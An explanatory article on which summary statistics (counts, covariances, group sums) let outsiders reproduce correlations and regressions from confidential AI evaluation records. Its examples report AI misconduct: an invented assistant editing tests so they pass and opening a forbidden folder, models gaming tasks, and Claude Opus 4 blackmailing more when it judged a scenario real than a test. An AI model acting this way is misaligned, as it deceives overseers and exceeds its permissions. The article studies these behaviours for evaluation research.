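# Sharing summary statistics from confidential AI evaluations: which numbers outside researchers need to study correlations, and what those numbers reveal

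## What does an evaluation record contain, and why would its owner share only a summary?

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do when left to act on its own. An evaluator, such as the company that built the model, a government institute or a university group, gives the model a set of questions or tasks, records what happens and grades the results. Each question or task is called an item, each attempt at an item is a run, and whatever the model writes or does in a run, including any written reasoning, is the model output. The public usually sees only summary statistics, which are numbers computed from many runs, such as the share of items the model got right. The item-level data used to compute them is a table with one row per item or run.

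Outside researchers often want to know whether two things go together, such as whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test, or cheats more when it thinks for longer. An average cannot answer these questions. The full table would largely answer them, but its owner often has good reasons to keep it confidential. The owner can instead publish a few numbers besides the average, chosen so that outsiders can study correlations without seeing any rows. Whether that works depends on what the rows contain and which parts of them need hiding.

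Plenty of item-level data is already public. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) comes with an archive, OpenEval, of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many benchmarks (standard test sets), used average scores because many of the benchmarks had no item-level results available. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the comparison without changing any answers.

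### One row per run

In this small invented record, an office assistant attempts each of three items twice. The last two columns are recorded features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Run | Item | Model output | Score | Mentions being tested | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the failing program; do not edit the tests | Notes that this looks like a benchmark, then repairs the program | 1 | 1 | 0 |
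| 2 | Same item | Edits the tests so that they pass | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Summarise the sales file; do not open the payroll folder | Writes the summary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Same item | Opens the payroll folder to fill a gap, then writes the summary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Book a meeting room; do not cancel other bookings | Wonders whether this is a test, reports that no room is free | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Same item | Finds a free room and books it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

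To fill in the feature columns, someone has to define what counts as mentioning a test, and usually a second language model, the judge, applies that definition to every output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge graded 3,000 outputs from each of six models on a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0. For Olmo3-32B, about 6.1% of outputs scored 1 or more, but only 0.13% scored 2 or more. The yes/no column for that model therefore contains roughly 183 ones if the analyst sets the cutoff at 1, or 4 if the cutoff is 2, and any count or correlation computed from the column depends on that choice.

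A developer that tests its own model holds every column of the evaluation record. When an outside evaluator tests the model, usually through an interface on the developer's servers, the columns are split between the evaluator and the developer.

| Column | Who holds it when an outsider tests |
|---|---|
| Item | The evaluator, though the text passes through the developer's servers |
| Model output: answers and actions | Both |
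| Model output: full reasoning | The developer; the evaluator sometimes gets it, or gets a summary |
| Score | The evaluator |
| Mentions being tested | Whoever can read the reasoning |
| Breaks a rule | The evaluator |

For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. They varied twelve features of the set-up and recorded whether the model did something humans would disapprove of. They also examined whether the models' reasoning mentioned a test, but for many models they had no reasoning to read, or only summaries of it, so they restricted this analysis to models whose reasoning they could read consistently.

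Computing a correlation requires both values from each run. If only the developer can fill in "mentions being tested" and only the evaluator can fill in "breaks a rule", neither can compute the correlation alone. Exchanging totals is not enough, because if two of six runs mention being tested and two break a rule, the number that do both could be zero, one or two.

### What secrecy protects

The best-documented reason for secrecy is to keep test questions out of training data. Once a model has trained on them, its score no longer measures what it can do with new problems. Researchers call the presence of test questions or answers in training data contamination. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured its effect by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test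 problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Scores stayed near the baseline up to 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at about 100. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models fell back to the level of the clean ones, because they had memorised text without gaining any general skill.

Cross-entropy loss is a more sensitive measure and reveals the leak with far fewer copies. The loss is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve L = E + C₀ · C^(−α) to it, where C is the amount of computing spent on training and E, the irreducible error, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. E fell from 3.594 with no copies in the training data to 0.0347 with 316. With even one copy, almost all the models reached a loss below 3.594, which the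 curve implies that no amount of training on clean data could achieve. The largest model had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the thresholds of 10 and 100 copies should not be applied to frontier models. Within the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

Released models show the problem too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing past the answer. It counted a leak only if the model then wrote out a different test question in full, with its reference answer, when neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1% and none. With no credit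 for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, and it fell from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some leaked items anyway. But it reproduced one solution complete with a typing error from the original, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on the text.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* responds to this argument for withholding item-level data by saying that openness can help, because developers can filter known questions out of their training data and outsiders can investigate suspected leaks. Filtering only works if developers choose to do it. The paper also accepts held-out items, verified access and embargoes as safeguards. These seem sensible, but each leaves most researchers without some or all of the rows they need for their questions, either temporarily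 or permanently.

Withholding the full record can also hide why models score well, as an example from the same paper shows. It analysed 1,000 items from bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which, and found that the items fell into three clusters according to how models scored on them. The clusters matched the correct answers, with "sheep" items making up one cluster and "wolf" items making up most of another. Models were apparently succeeding partly because they favoured certain animals. Average scores could not have revealed this pattern, and finding it required the item text as well as the scores on each item.

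Competitors can train their own models on a model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories drew over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one of them tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A thousand published outputs would be of little use to a rival, since even the smallest of the three campaigns used over 150,000 exchanges. This reason for withholding outputs is stronger for records as large as the one Järviniemi and colleagues collected, although they published their transcripts, and for full reasoning, which developers often do not show to customers.

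Some items and outputs are dangerous in themselves. Questions about handling pathogens, together with a model's good answers, could instruct an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, therefore recommends publishing accuracy figures and high-level findings, sharing detailed methods only within trusted networks, and limiting private datasets and specific weaknesses to people who need them to make a decision. It adds that the right tier can depend on the result. Even a summary can be unsafe, because naming a model that gives harmful answers and has poor safeguards shows attackers which model to use.

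Records can also contain people's private data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that training data may include large amounts of material from users, and that releasing it, or even sharing it privately, could conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The same reasoning applies to a test that a developer builds from its users' conversations, because the record's item column then contains those users' words.

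The remaining concern is that releasing results could hurt the company's business. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public, and the loss of trade secrets to competitors. Summaries can protect the trade secrets but not the reputation, because a journalist could write a headline about how often a model breaks rules from the count alone.

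Charnock and colleagues also describe how much a developer might tell an outside evaluator about its own internal tests. The least detailed disclosures are yes/no attestations. For instance, OpenAI told the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. More detailed disclosures include methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the most detailed include full reports and transcripts. Joint counts and covariances would fit between the attestations and the transcripts.

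### Privacy on both sides

Bucknall and colleagues argue that AI evaluators need privacy as well as developers, and that current methods neglect this need. In their formal definition, the model owner M and the evaluator E each have a set of things they want to keep from the other, P_M and P_E, and a set of things they require from the other, R_M and R_E. A privacy problem exists when one side requires something the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual when this happens in both directions, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

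Developers want to hide their models' weights, architecture and training data, all of which evaluators could use. With the training data, for example, evaluators could check whether a model had memorised an impressive answer. Evaluators, in turn, want to hide their questions, and often their methods and metrics too, because a developer that knows the metric can tune its model to it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the case of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel.

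Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no explicit need to read the evaluator's questions. But it does want assurance that evaluators, whose job may include provoking dangerous behaviour, stay within agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that is to watch them work. The claim that the problem is mutual therefore depends largely on whether the developer has to watch evaluators to get that assurance. At present evaluators have little defence against being watched, because every question goes through the developer's interface. Some developers offer to retain no data, but it is unclear how an evaluator could verify this. Because of this risk, the makers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully held-out questions away from it.

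Most of the proposed alternatives that Bucknall and colleagues review don't address the evaluator's privacy. One would let auditors run queries on a private model, but the owner must read and approve all the code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but both assume that the owner sees the whole audit. An early trial with secure enclaves, which are hardware-protected computing environments, did address the evaluator's privacy, but it showed the evaluator the model's architecture.

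One objection to keeping tests secret is that the public can't scrutinize them. Another is that developers can help evaluators if they know what the evaluators are doing. After reading an outside audit, Anthropic once said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and giving them more information about the model instead of showing developers the tests. They accept that evaluators would then have to rediscover some things the developer already knows. That duplicated work looks like a serious problem when time is short, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

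### Five statistics and three hypotheses

Summary numbers are attractive here because either side can release them without handing over questions or reasoning. The table below lists the ones that matter most for correlations. In the formulas, xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of two of the record's columns in run i, n is the number of runs, and Σ means the sum over all runs. The table's last column applies each formula to the invented record, with x for "mentions being tested" and y for "breaks a rule".

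| Statistic | Formula | Meaning | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | x̄ = Σxᵢ / n | The total shared equally among the runs; for a yes/no column, the share of yeses. | 0.33 for both columns |
| Variance | sₓ² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) | How widely the values spread around their average. | 0.27 for both columns |
| Covariance | sₓᵧ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / (n − 1) | Whether runs that are high on one column tend to be high (positive) or low (negative) on the other. | −0.13 |
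| Pearson correlation | r = sₓᵧ / (sₓ · sᵧ) | The covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so that units no longer matter. | −0.50 |
| Standard error of an average | SE = sₓ / √n | The typical distance between the average and its true value that comes from having a limited sample. | 0.21 |

A correlation also has a standard error, roughly √((1 − r²) / (n − 2)). For the six runs this is 0.43, nearly as large as the correlation itself, so the record is far too small to show that mentioning a test and breaking a rule are related.

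An outsider with a real record might start from that same hypothesis, that a model breaks rules less often when its reasoning mentions a test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider first whether the situation was an evaluation or real. Over 500 runs, it stated that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in an evaluation and 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

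A third factor may also affect both columns. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict between the model's goals and its employer's made bad behaviour more likely. In the Claude 4.5 models, it also raised the odds of the model mentioning testing, by up to about a factor of two. Pooling runs with and without such a conflict could therefore hide a real tendency for the model to behave better when it suspects a test. An outsider would need separate numbers for each condition to check this.

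Another hypothesis is that models cheat more when they reason for longer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak positive relationship between reasoning effort and the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks, with large differences between models. Testing this on other evaluations requires adding a column for effort and calculating a covariance for each model. Very few of the runs in the 2026 study contain visible mentions of testing, so they would give a very uncertain estimate of how suspicion relates to cheating.

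The last example compares models with each other to see whether more capable models react more strongly when their goals conflict with their employer's. Järviniemi and colleagues found that they do. They call this their most consistent trend across capability levels, though it varied substantially between models, and they trust it less than their results for individual models. Here each model contributes one row. With 23 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.22, and collecting more runs from the same models does little to shrink it.

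## Which numbers are enough to reproduce a correlation or a regression exactly?

Suppose a developer runs one model 1,000 times on its private tests, and the model mentions being tested in 300 runs, breaks a rule in 120 and does both in 20. The totals of 300 and 120 alone only narrow the correlation to between −0.24 and 0.56. Adding the count of 20 determines the correlation exactly, because the other cells of the two-by-two table follow by subtraction.

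| | Breaks a rule | Keeps the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Does not mention it | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The model broke a rule in 6.7% of the runs that mention a test and 14.3% of the others. For two yes/no columns, with nₓ yeses in one, nᵧ in the other and nₓᵧ runs that have both, the Pearson correlation simplifies to

r = (n·nₓᵧ − nₓ·nᵧ) / √(nₓ(n − nₓ) · nᵧ(n − nᵧ)) = (20,000 − 36,000) / 148,916 ≈ −0.107

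Its standard error is about 0.031, so the correlation lies 3.4 standard errors below zero.

The four inner counts contain everything in these two columns except which run was which. An outsider could write out 20 rows with two yeses, 280 with a yes and a no, and so on, and reproduce the developer's two columns in every respect but row order. Any calculation that ignores row order would give the same result. However, the outsider could not link a row to anything else, such as the item or the model output. That link can matter even for the standard error, which would be too small if, say, all 20 double-yes runs were attempts at the same item.

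### Adding a third variable

A table of counts becomes unwieldy when a column, such as a difficulty rating or the length of the model's reasoning, can take many values. The covariance matrix is more compact. It lists the covariance of every pair of variables, with each variable's variance on the diagonal, which is enough to calculate every Pearson correlation.

Suppose the developer also rates the difficulty of every item, and that the rating correlates 0.4 with mentioning a test and −0.3 with breaking a rule. In other words, the model suspects a test more often on hard items and also breaks fewer rules on them. This alone could produce a negative correlation between suspicion and rule-breaking. A partial correlation checks for that. It is the correlation left between two variables, x and y, after subtracting from each whatever a straight line in a third variable, d, predicts:

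rₓᵧ.d = (rₓᵧ − rₓd · rᵧd) / √((1 − rₓd²)(1 − rᵧd²)) = (−0.107 + 0.120) / 0.874 ≈ 0.01

The apparent link disappears. The standard error is about 0.03, so a weak link in either direction is still possible, but the original −0.107 is no longer evidence that suspicion makes the model behave well. The outsider needed only three correlations and the number of runs to calculate this.

An outsider can't tell from the covariance matrix alone whether to make such an adjustment, because the covariances are the same whichever way the causes run. The outsider also has to know how the test was built. Adjusting for difficulty is reasonable because the developer sets it before the run starts. Adjusting for reasoning length is riskier. If suspicion makes the model think for longer, and thinking for longer makes it behave, the adjustment would remove part of the effect that the outsider wants to measure.

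### Why averages and covariances are enough

Linear regression handles any number of such variables together. It predicts an outcome yᵢ as a weighted sum of predictors and picks the weights, or coefficients, that make the squared errors as small as possible. Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024), in *Linear mixed modelling of federated data*, show why this never requires the individual rows. Write xᵢ for the predictors of run i, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and β for the coefficients. Multiplying out the squared errors gives

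Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² = Σyᵢ² − 2(Σyᵢxᵢᵀ)β + βᵀ(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)β

The coefficients are the same for every run, so we can move them outside the sums. The sums then contain only the squares of the outcome, the products of the outcome with each predictor, and the products of the predictors with one another. Two datasets with the same sums have the same total squared error for every β, and so the same best β.

The sums in turn follow from the sample size, the averages and the covariance matrix:

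Σyᵢ² = (n − 1)sᵧ² + nȳ²  and  Σxᵢyᵢ = (n − 1)sₓᵧ + n·x̄·ȳ

In the running example, the covariance is −0.016016. Multiplying it by 999 gives −16, and adding 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.12 = 36 gives 20, the number of runs that did both.

The coefficients and their standard errors are then

β̂ = (Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σxᵢyᵢ  and  SE(β̂ⱼ) = √(σ̂² · [(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

where σ̂² is the total squared error divided by n − p, and p is the number of variables including the outcome. Statisticians call numbers with this property sufficient statistics: under a stated model, they give the same estimates as the full data. The stated model here is a straight-line relationship plus independent, normally distributed errors with the same spread everywhere.

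For the 1,000 runs, regressing rule-breaking on mentions of a test gives a coefficient of −0.076, with a standard error of 0.022. This coefficient is the rule-breaking rate in runs that mention a test (6.7%) minus the rate in runs that don't (14.3%). Adding difficulty as a second predictor changes the coefficient to +0.011, with a standard error of 0.023.

The equal-spread assumption is false for any yes/no outcome whose rate varies, since a rate of 14% produces more scatter than one of 7%. Robust standard errors allow for this. Limpoco and colleagues show that they can also be computed from summaries if the owner adds third and fourth joint moments, which are averages of products of three and four columns. For two yes/no columns, the four counts already determine these moments. The correction is small here, changing the standard error of the gap from 0.022 to 0.020, but it could matter more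 when one group of runs is tiny.

All the sums must also come from the same runs. If a developer can't classify the reasoning in some runs, it has to leave those runs out of every sum. Otherwise the covariances will describe different sets of runs and may be inconsistent with one another. Limpoco and colleagues assume that every row is complete.

### How many numbers that takes

For p variables, the owner publishes one sample size, p averages and p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances, a total of 1 + p + p(p + 1)/2 numbers. Each yes/no variable reduces the total by one, because its average determines its variance. The example with the difficulty rating has two yes/no variables, so it takes 8 numbers instead of 10.

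| Variables | Any numerical columns | All yes/no | Counts of every yes/no combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 36 | 29 | 128 |
| 10 | 66 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 231 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

The number of statistics needed does not depend on the number of runs. With two yes/no variables, the covariance route and the full table of counts each need four numbers and contain the same information. With three or more, the full table contains more information. For three variables, the covariance route's seven numbers determine how often each pair of features occurs together, but not how often all three do.

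An outsider can sometimes supply part of the matrix. *GENMETA-Lite* (2026) combines coefficients from smaller regressions, each with only some of the predictors, into the coefficients of the full regression. The method requires the products of the predictors with each other, but these can come from a reference sample that doesn't include the outcome. Suppose the developer published only how rule-breaking varies with mentions of a test and, separately, with difficulty. The outsider would still need the correlation between mentions and difficulty, which is 0.4 here, and could estimate it from new runs of the same model on similar items. An error in that estimate would affect the result. For example, if the outsider used a different model, for which the correlation was 0.2, the partial correlation would be −0.05 instead of 0.01.

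### Making up rows that give the right answer

Most statistical software expects a table of rows. Limpoco and colleagues therefore have the analyst invent one with the right summaries:

1. Fill a table of n rows and p columns with random numbers from any distribution.
2. Calculate the averages μᵣ and the covariance matrix of these random numbers.
3. Replace each random row rᵢ with πᵢ = μ_d + L_d Lᵣ⁻¹(rᵢ − μᵣ), where μ_d contains the real averages.

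L_d and Lᵣ are triangular square roots of the real and the random covariance matrix, meaning that each one multiplied by its own transpose gives the corresponding covariance matrix. Subtracting μᵣ centres the random numbers, Lᵣ⁻¹ removes their accidental correlations, L_d puts in the real ones, and μ_d shifts everything to the real averages. With a single column, this rescales the numbers to the right standard deviation and shifts them to the right average. The triangular roots don't always exist, for instance when a yes/no column has the same value in every row. Limpoco and colleagues give a variant for such cases that uses eigenvectors.

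The artificial table matches the real summaries exactly, not just on average, so one table is enough. Its individual rows are meaningless. In the running example, an artificial run might have a value of 0.63 or −0.2 for "mentions being tested", but a regression on all 1,000 artificial runs would still give the developer's coefficients and standard errors.

Limpoco and colleagues tested this on public records of COVID-19 tests from a children's hospital in Pennsylvania. After removing incomplete records and clinics with only one patient, they had 15,068 records from 70 clinics. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of amplification cycles a test needed to detect the virus (more cycles mean less virus). The predictors were age, gender, their product, and whether the patient used a drive-through site. They summarised each clinic separately, generated artificial patients for it, and fitted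 the same model to the artificial and the real patients.

The real and artificial data gave the same coefficients, standard errors, confidence intervals and estimated differences between clinics, to every printed digit. Only the residuals, the gaps between individual outcomes and the model's predictions, differed. The real residuals were very lopsided. On a standardised scale, three quarters of them were above 0.14 and none exceeded 1.2, but the lowest was −9.3. The artificial ones ranged almost symmetrically from −4.6 to 3.7. An analyst who plotted the artificial residuals would have seen no sign of the model's poor fit to the real data.

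Limpoco and colleagues accept that the method rules out checking residuals, but argue that non-normal errors do little harm to regression coefficients as long as someone deals with outliers. That seems fair for 15,000 records but less reassuring for a few hundred runs, especially since an outsider can't see whether there are outliers. The data owner could check the residuals and publish a few percentiles of them.

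Rounding can also introduce errors. When Limpoco and colleagues rounded all their summaries to two decimal places, the estimates changed only from the third decimal place. Rounding has a larger effect in the running example, where the covariance of −0.016 becomes −0.02 and the correlation changes from −0.107 to about −0.13. Rates of rare behaviour have small variances and covariances, so an owner should publish more digits, or whole-number counts where possible.

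Artificial rows also can't show how well a regression would predict new runs. Normally an analyst would fit it on one part of the data and test it on the rest, but here there are no real rows to divide. In genetics, where researchers often have only summaries, *On self-training of summary data with genetic applications* (2025) partly solves this problem by simulating plausible summaries for a training part and a validation part. An AI developer can more easily split the real runs at random and publish summaries for each half. This doubles the number of published figures but loses no information, because the sums for the two halves add up to the sums for the whole.

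### Runs from several settings

Evaluations often combine different settings, such as the 11 simulated ones that the UK AI Security Institute used, and a model may break rules more often in some than in others whatever it suspects. Hospitals differ in a similar way, and medical statisticians handle this with a linear mixed model. It estimates coefficients shared by all the groups, and lets each group have its own baseline:

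yₕᵢ = xₕᵢᵀβ + uₕ + εₕᵢ

Here uₕ is the deviation of group h from the general baseline. The model treats these deviations as random draws with variance τ², and the remaining errors εₕᵢ as random draws with variance σ². In richer versions, the coefficients can also differ between groups.

Fitting this model looks harder to do from summaries. Runs in the same group share uₕ and are therefore correlated, and the right way to weight them depends on τ² and σ², which are unknown at the start. Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm*, used a standard matrix identity to separate the data from these unknowns. When only the baselines differ, the weighted product of two columns x and y within group h becomes

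(1/σ²) · [Σxy − τ²/(σ² + nₕτ²) · Σx · Σy]

From the data, the calculation needs only each group's size, totals and sums of products. An analyst who has these can try any values of τ² and σ² without asking the owner for more. An ordinary regression needs the same numbers. For the 11 test settings and three variables of the running example, there are 88 of them.

Luo and colleagues checked the method on 47,756 COVID-19 patients in 538 hospitals, whose individual records they could also see. The estimated effects of age, illness and other factors on the length of the hospital stay, and their standard errors, were identical with and without those records. They then applied the method to 120,609 patients from 11 data sources in the United States, Spain and South Korea that shared only aggregated data.

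The standard errors in such a model depend on the assumed pattern of correlation within groups. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) shows that the same group summaries also yield cluster-robust standard errors, which remain valid when that pattern is wrong. These are too small when there are few groups, such as the 11 here. Simple corrections that multiply by a constant can be computed from the summaries, but two more refined corrections, CR2 and CR3, need the individual rows.

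### Outliers, ranks and curves

These exact results depend only on averages and products of pairs, and they describe only straight-line relationships, so very different records can give the same results. If reasoning length and a cheating score are unrelated across 99 runs, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, adding one run with a value of 10 on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.5. A record in which longer reasoning steadily goes with more cheating could have exactly the same averages and covariance matrix as those 100 runs.

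A rank correlation would differ between the two records. It replaces each value with its position in the order from lowest to highest, so an extreme value counts no more than any other top value. It would be about 0.03 in the record with the outlier and about 0.48 in the other, if the other's values follow a bell curve. Because both records have the same covariance matrix, no formula can derive the rank correlation from that matrix alone. The owner can solve this by adding the ranks as extra columns before calculating the covariances. Yes/no columns don't need rank columns, because ranking them only rescales the zeros and ones.

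A correlation can also miss a curved relationship. Suppose a model breaks rules in 40% of runs on the easiest and hardest items, 10% on those next to them and 0% on those in the middle, with equally many runs at each of the five levels. Difficulty then matters a great deal, but its correlation with rule-breaking is exactly zero. A regression could pick up the curve if the owner had included the square of the difficulty rating as a column. Likewise, to test whether suspicion matters more on hard items, an outsider needs a column with the product of suspicion and difficulty.

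Limpoco and colleagues therefore ask data owners to summarise the original variables along with the logarithms and squares of numerical variables and the products of pairs of variables. The running example would need up to 21 numbers if it had five columns instead of three. The owner also has to anticipate which transformations and products outside researchers will want.

### Summaries by group of identical runs

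*You Only Compress Once* (Wong, Forsell and colleagues, 2021) describes a more flexible summary, developed at Netflix to run regressions quickly on enormous experiments. The method also suits confidential data, although secrecy was not its purpose. It groups all rows with identical predictors and stores each group's size, the sum of its outcomes and the sum of its squared outcomes.

Group sizes and averages alone already give exact regression coefficients. They don't give exact standard errors, because they omit the spread inside each group. Outcomes of 1, 1 and 2 have the same average as 0, 0 and 4, but their squares sum to 6 and 16. With the sum of squares, the squared error of group g follows from the prediction ŷ_g that all its rows share:

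n_g·ŷ_g² − 2ŷ_g·Σy + Σy²

Researchers can add these up over the groups to get the ordinary standard errors, or keep them separate to get the robust ones without needing third and fourth moments. Wong and colleagues extend the method to correlated observations, such as repeated measurements of one user, but this requires more detailed groups.

If the difficulty rating in the running example has five levels, there are ten groups, because each level is split by whether a test is mentioned. For a yes/no outcome, the sum of squares equals the sum, so each group needs only its count and its sum, or 20 numbers in total. The covariance matrix with its extra columns has about as many numbers, but these 20 are much more useful because they contain everything in the three columns except the order of the rows. An outsider can use them to test any curve or combination of the two predictors, including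 ones the developer never thought of.

The method depends on rows having identical predictors. If a column records reasoning length to the exact word, nearly every run forms its own group, and the summary turns into the item-level data. Wong and colleagues suggest rounding such columns or sorting them into bins. They show that in a randomised experiment this keeps the estimated treatment effect consistent, meaning that it still approaches the true effect as the sample grows. This result would apply to a feature that an evaluator assigns to runs at random, but not to mentions of a test, because the model's own behaviour determines when they occur. When studying those mentions, sorting difficulty into wide bins would leave some of the confounding in place.

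### Logistic regression

A linear regression on a yes/no outcome can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Researchers therefore often use logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is now the probability of a yes. It chooses the coefficients that maximise

ℓ(β) = Σyᵢxᵢᵀβ − Σ log(1 + exp(xᵢᵀβ))

In the first term, β can be taken outside the sum as before. In the second, β stays inside the exponential with each run's predictors, so no short list of sums is enough to compute that term for every β. *Online Multiple Learning with Working Sufficient Statistics for Generalized Linear Models* notes that for non-normal data the sufficient statistics are often nearly as large as the data.

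Grouping still helps when the predictors take few values, because identical rows contribute identical terms. The four counts of the running example give an exact log-odds coefficient of −0.85 with a standard error of 0.26. But each further yes/no predictor doubles the number of possible groups. Twenty such predictors give over a million possible groups, so with 1,000 runs, most could be alone in their group.

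For continuous predictors, Limpoco, Faes and Hens (2024), in *Federated mixed effects logistic regression based on one-time shared summary statistics*, approximate the second term with a polynomial that can be computed from moments of the data. Maximising the polynomial version directly can give poor estimates, so they search numerically for artificial rows whose moments match the real ones, then run an ordinary logistic regression on those rows. In their simulations, moments up to the third order worked best. Averages and covariances alone gave unreliable confidence intervals for the larger effects, and fourth-order moments were hard to match in small groups. For seven variables, the third-order version needs 97 numbers by their count, besides the sample size, compared with 35 for a linear regression.

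They tried it on 6,330 records from 57 clinics of the same hospital, with a positive COVID-19 test as the outcome. The table gives some of the log-odds coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| Predictor | From summaries | From the records |
|---|---|---|
| Age (standardised) | 0.363 (0.052) | 0.338 (0.045) |
| Day of the pandemic (standardised) | −0.252 (0.065) | −0.253 (0.064) |
| Emergency patient | 1.197 (0.181) | 1.214 (0.182) |
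| Drive-through test | 0.250 (0.253) | 0.328 (0.245) |

The differences are all smaller than one standard error, and no predictor gained or lost statistical significance. But the approximation gets worse as effects grow. Limpoco and colleagues report that it held up for log-odds effects as high as 2.5, and they consider much larger effects rare in practice. Such effects may be more common in AI evaluations than in medicine. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the log-odds of blackmail differed by about 2.9 between the runs that Claude Opus 4 called real and those it called an evaluation. Four counts are enough to reproduce that comparison exactly, because both variables are yes/no, but an outside researcher who wanted to adjust for reasoning length would have to use the approximation outside its tested range.

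An owner willing to answer more than once can avoid the approximation. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, a review of health research, describes GLORE, a method that exchanges summary numbers repeatedly to produce the same logistic regression as pooling the records would. In each round, the owner calculates new sums from the records using the latest coefficient estimates.

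## What must accompany an average score before two models can be compared?

If two models average 65.5% and 63.0% on the same confidential test, an outsider can't tell from these averages alone whether one is really better, because the gap might come from the choice of test items or from random variation in the models' answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes also reporting the number of items, each model's standard error, and the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items.

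Miller treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. A model's true average is the average score it would get on the whole pool.

### The standard error of a gap

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two models' scores on item i. The gap between the averages is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ, and the variance of those differences is

s²(A−B) = s_A² + s_B² − 2r·s_A·s_B

where r is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of scores. Dividing by the number of items turns each variance into a squared standard error:

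SE(A−B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B)

This is the paired standard error. The last term accounts for models tending to fail the same hard items. If the test happens to contain many of these items, both averages drop and the gap between them hardly changes.

In Miller's invented example, the models Galleon and Dreadnought score 65.5% and 63.0% on the 5,000 problems of MATH. Each average has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the models' scores on individual problems have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the 2.5-point gap is therefore √(0.49 + 0.49 − 0.49) = 0.7 points. An outsider who didn't know the correlation would normally assume it was zero and get √0.98, or about 1.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points with the correlation and from about 0.6 to 4.4 without it. Both intervals are above zero, but if the gap were 1.7 points, only the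 interval calculated with the correlation would be.

For right/wrong scores, the number of items that both models solved can replace r. Here it is about 2,640, which leaves 635 that only Galleon solved and 510 that only Dreadnought solved. Only these 1,145 items affect the gap, so the gap's standard error is roughly √1,145 ≈ 34 items, which is again 0.7 points.

Pairing also lets an evaluator write fewer secret items. Miller calculates that, with pairing, a test needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5, evenly spread scores and no randomness in the answers. Without pairing, the same formula gives about 1,450.

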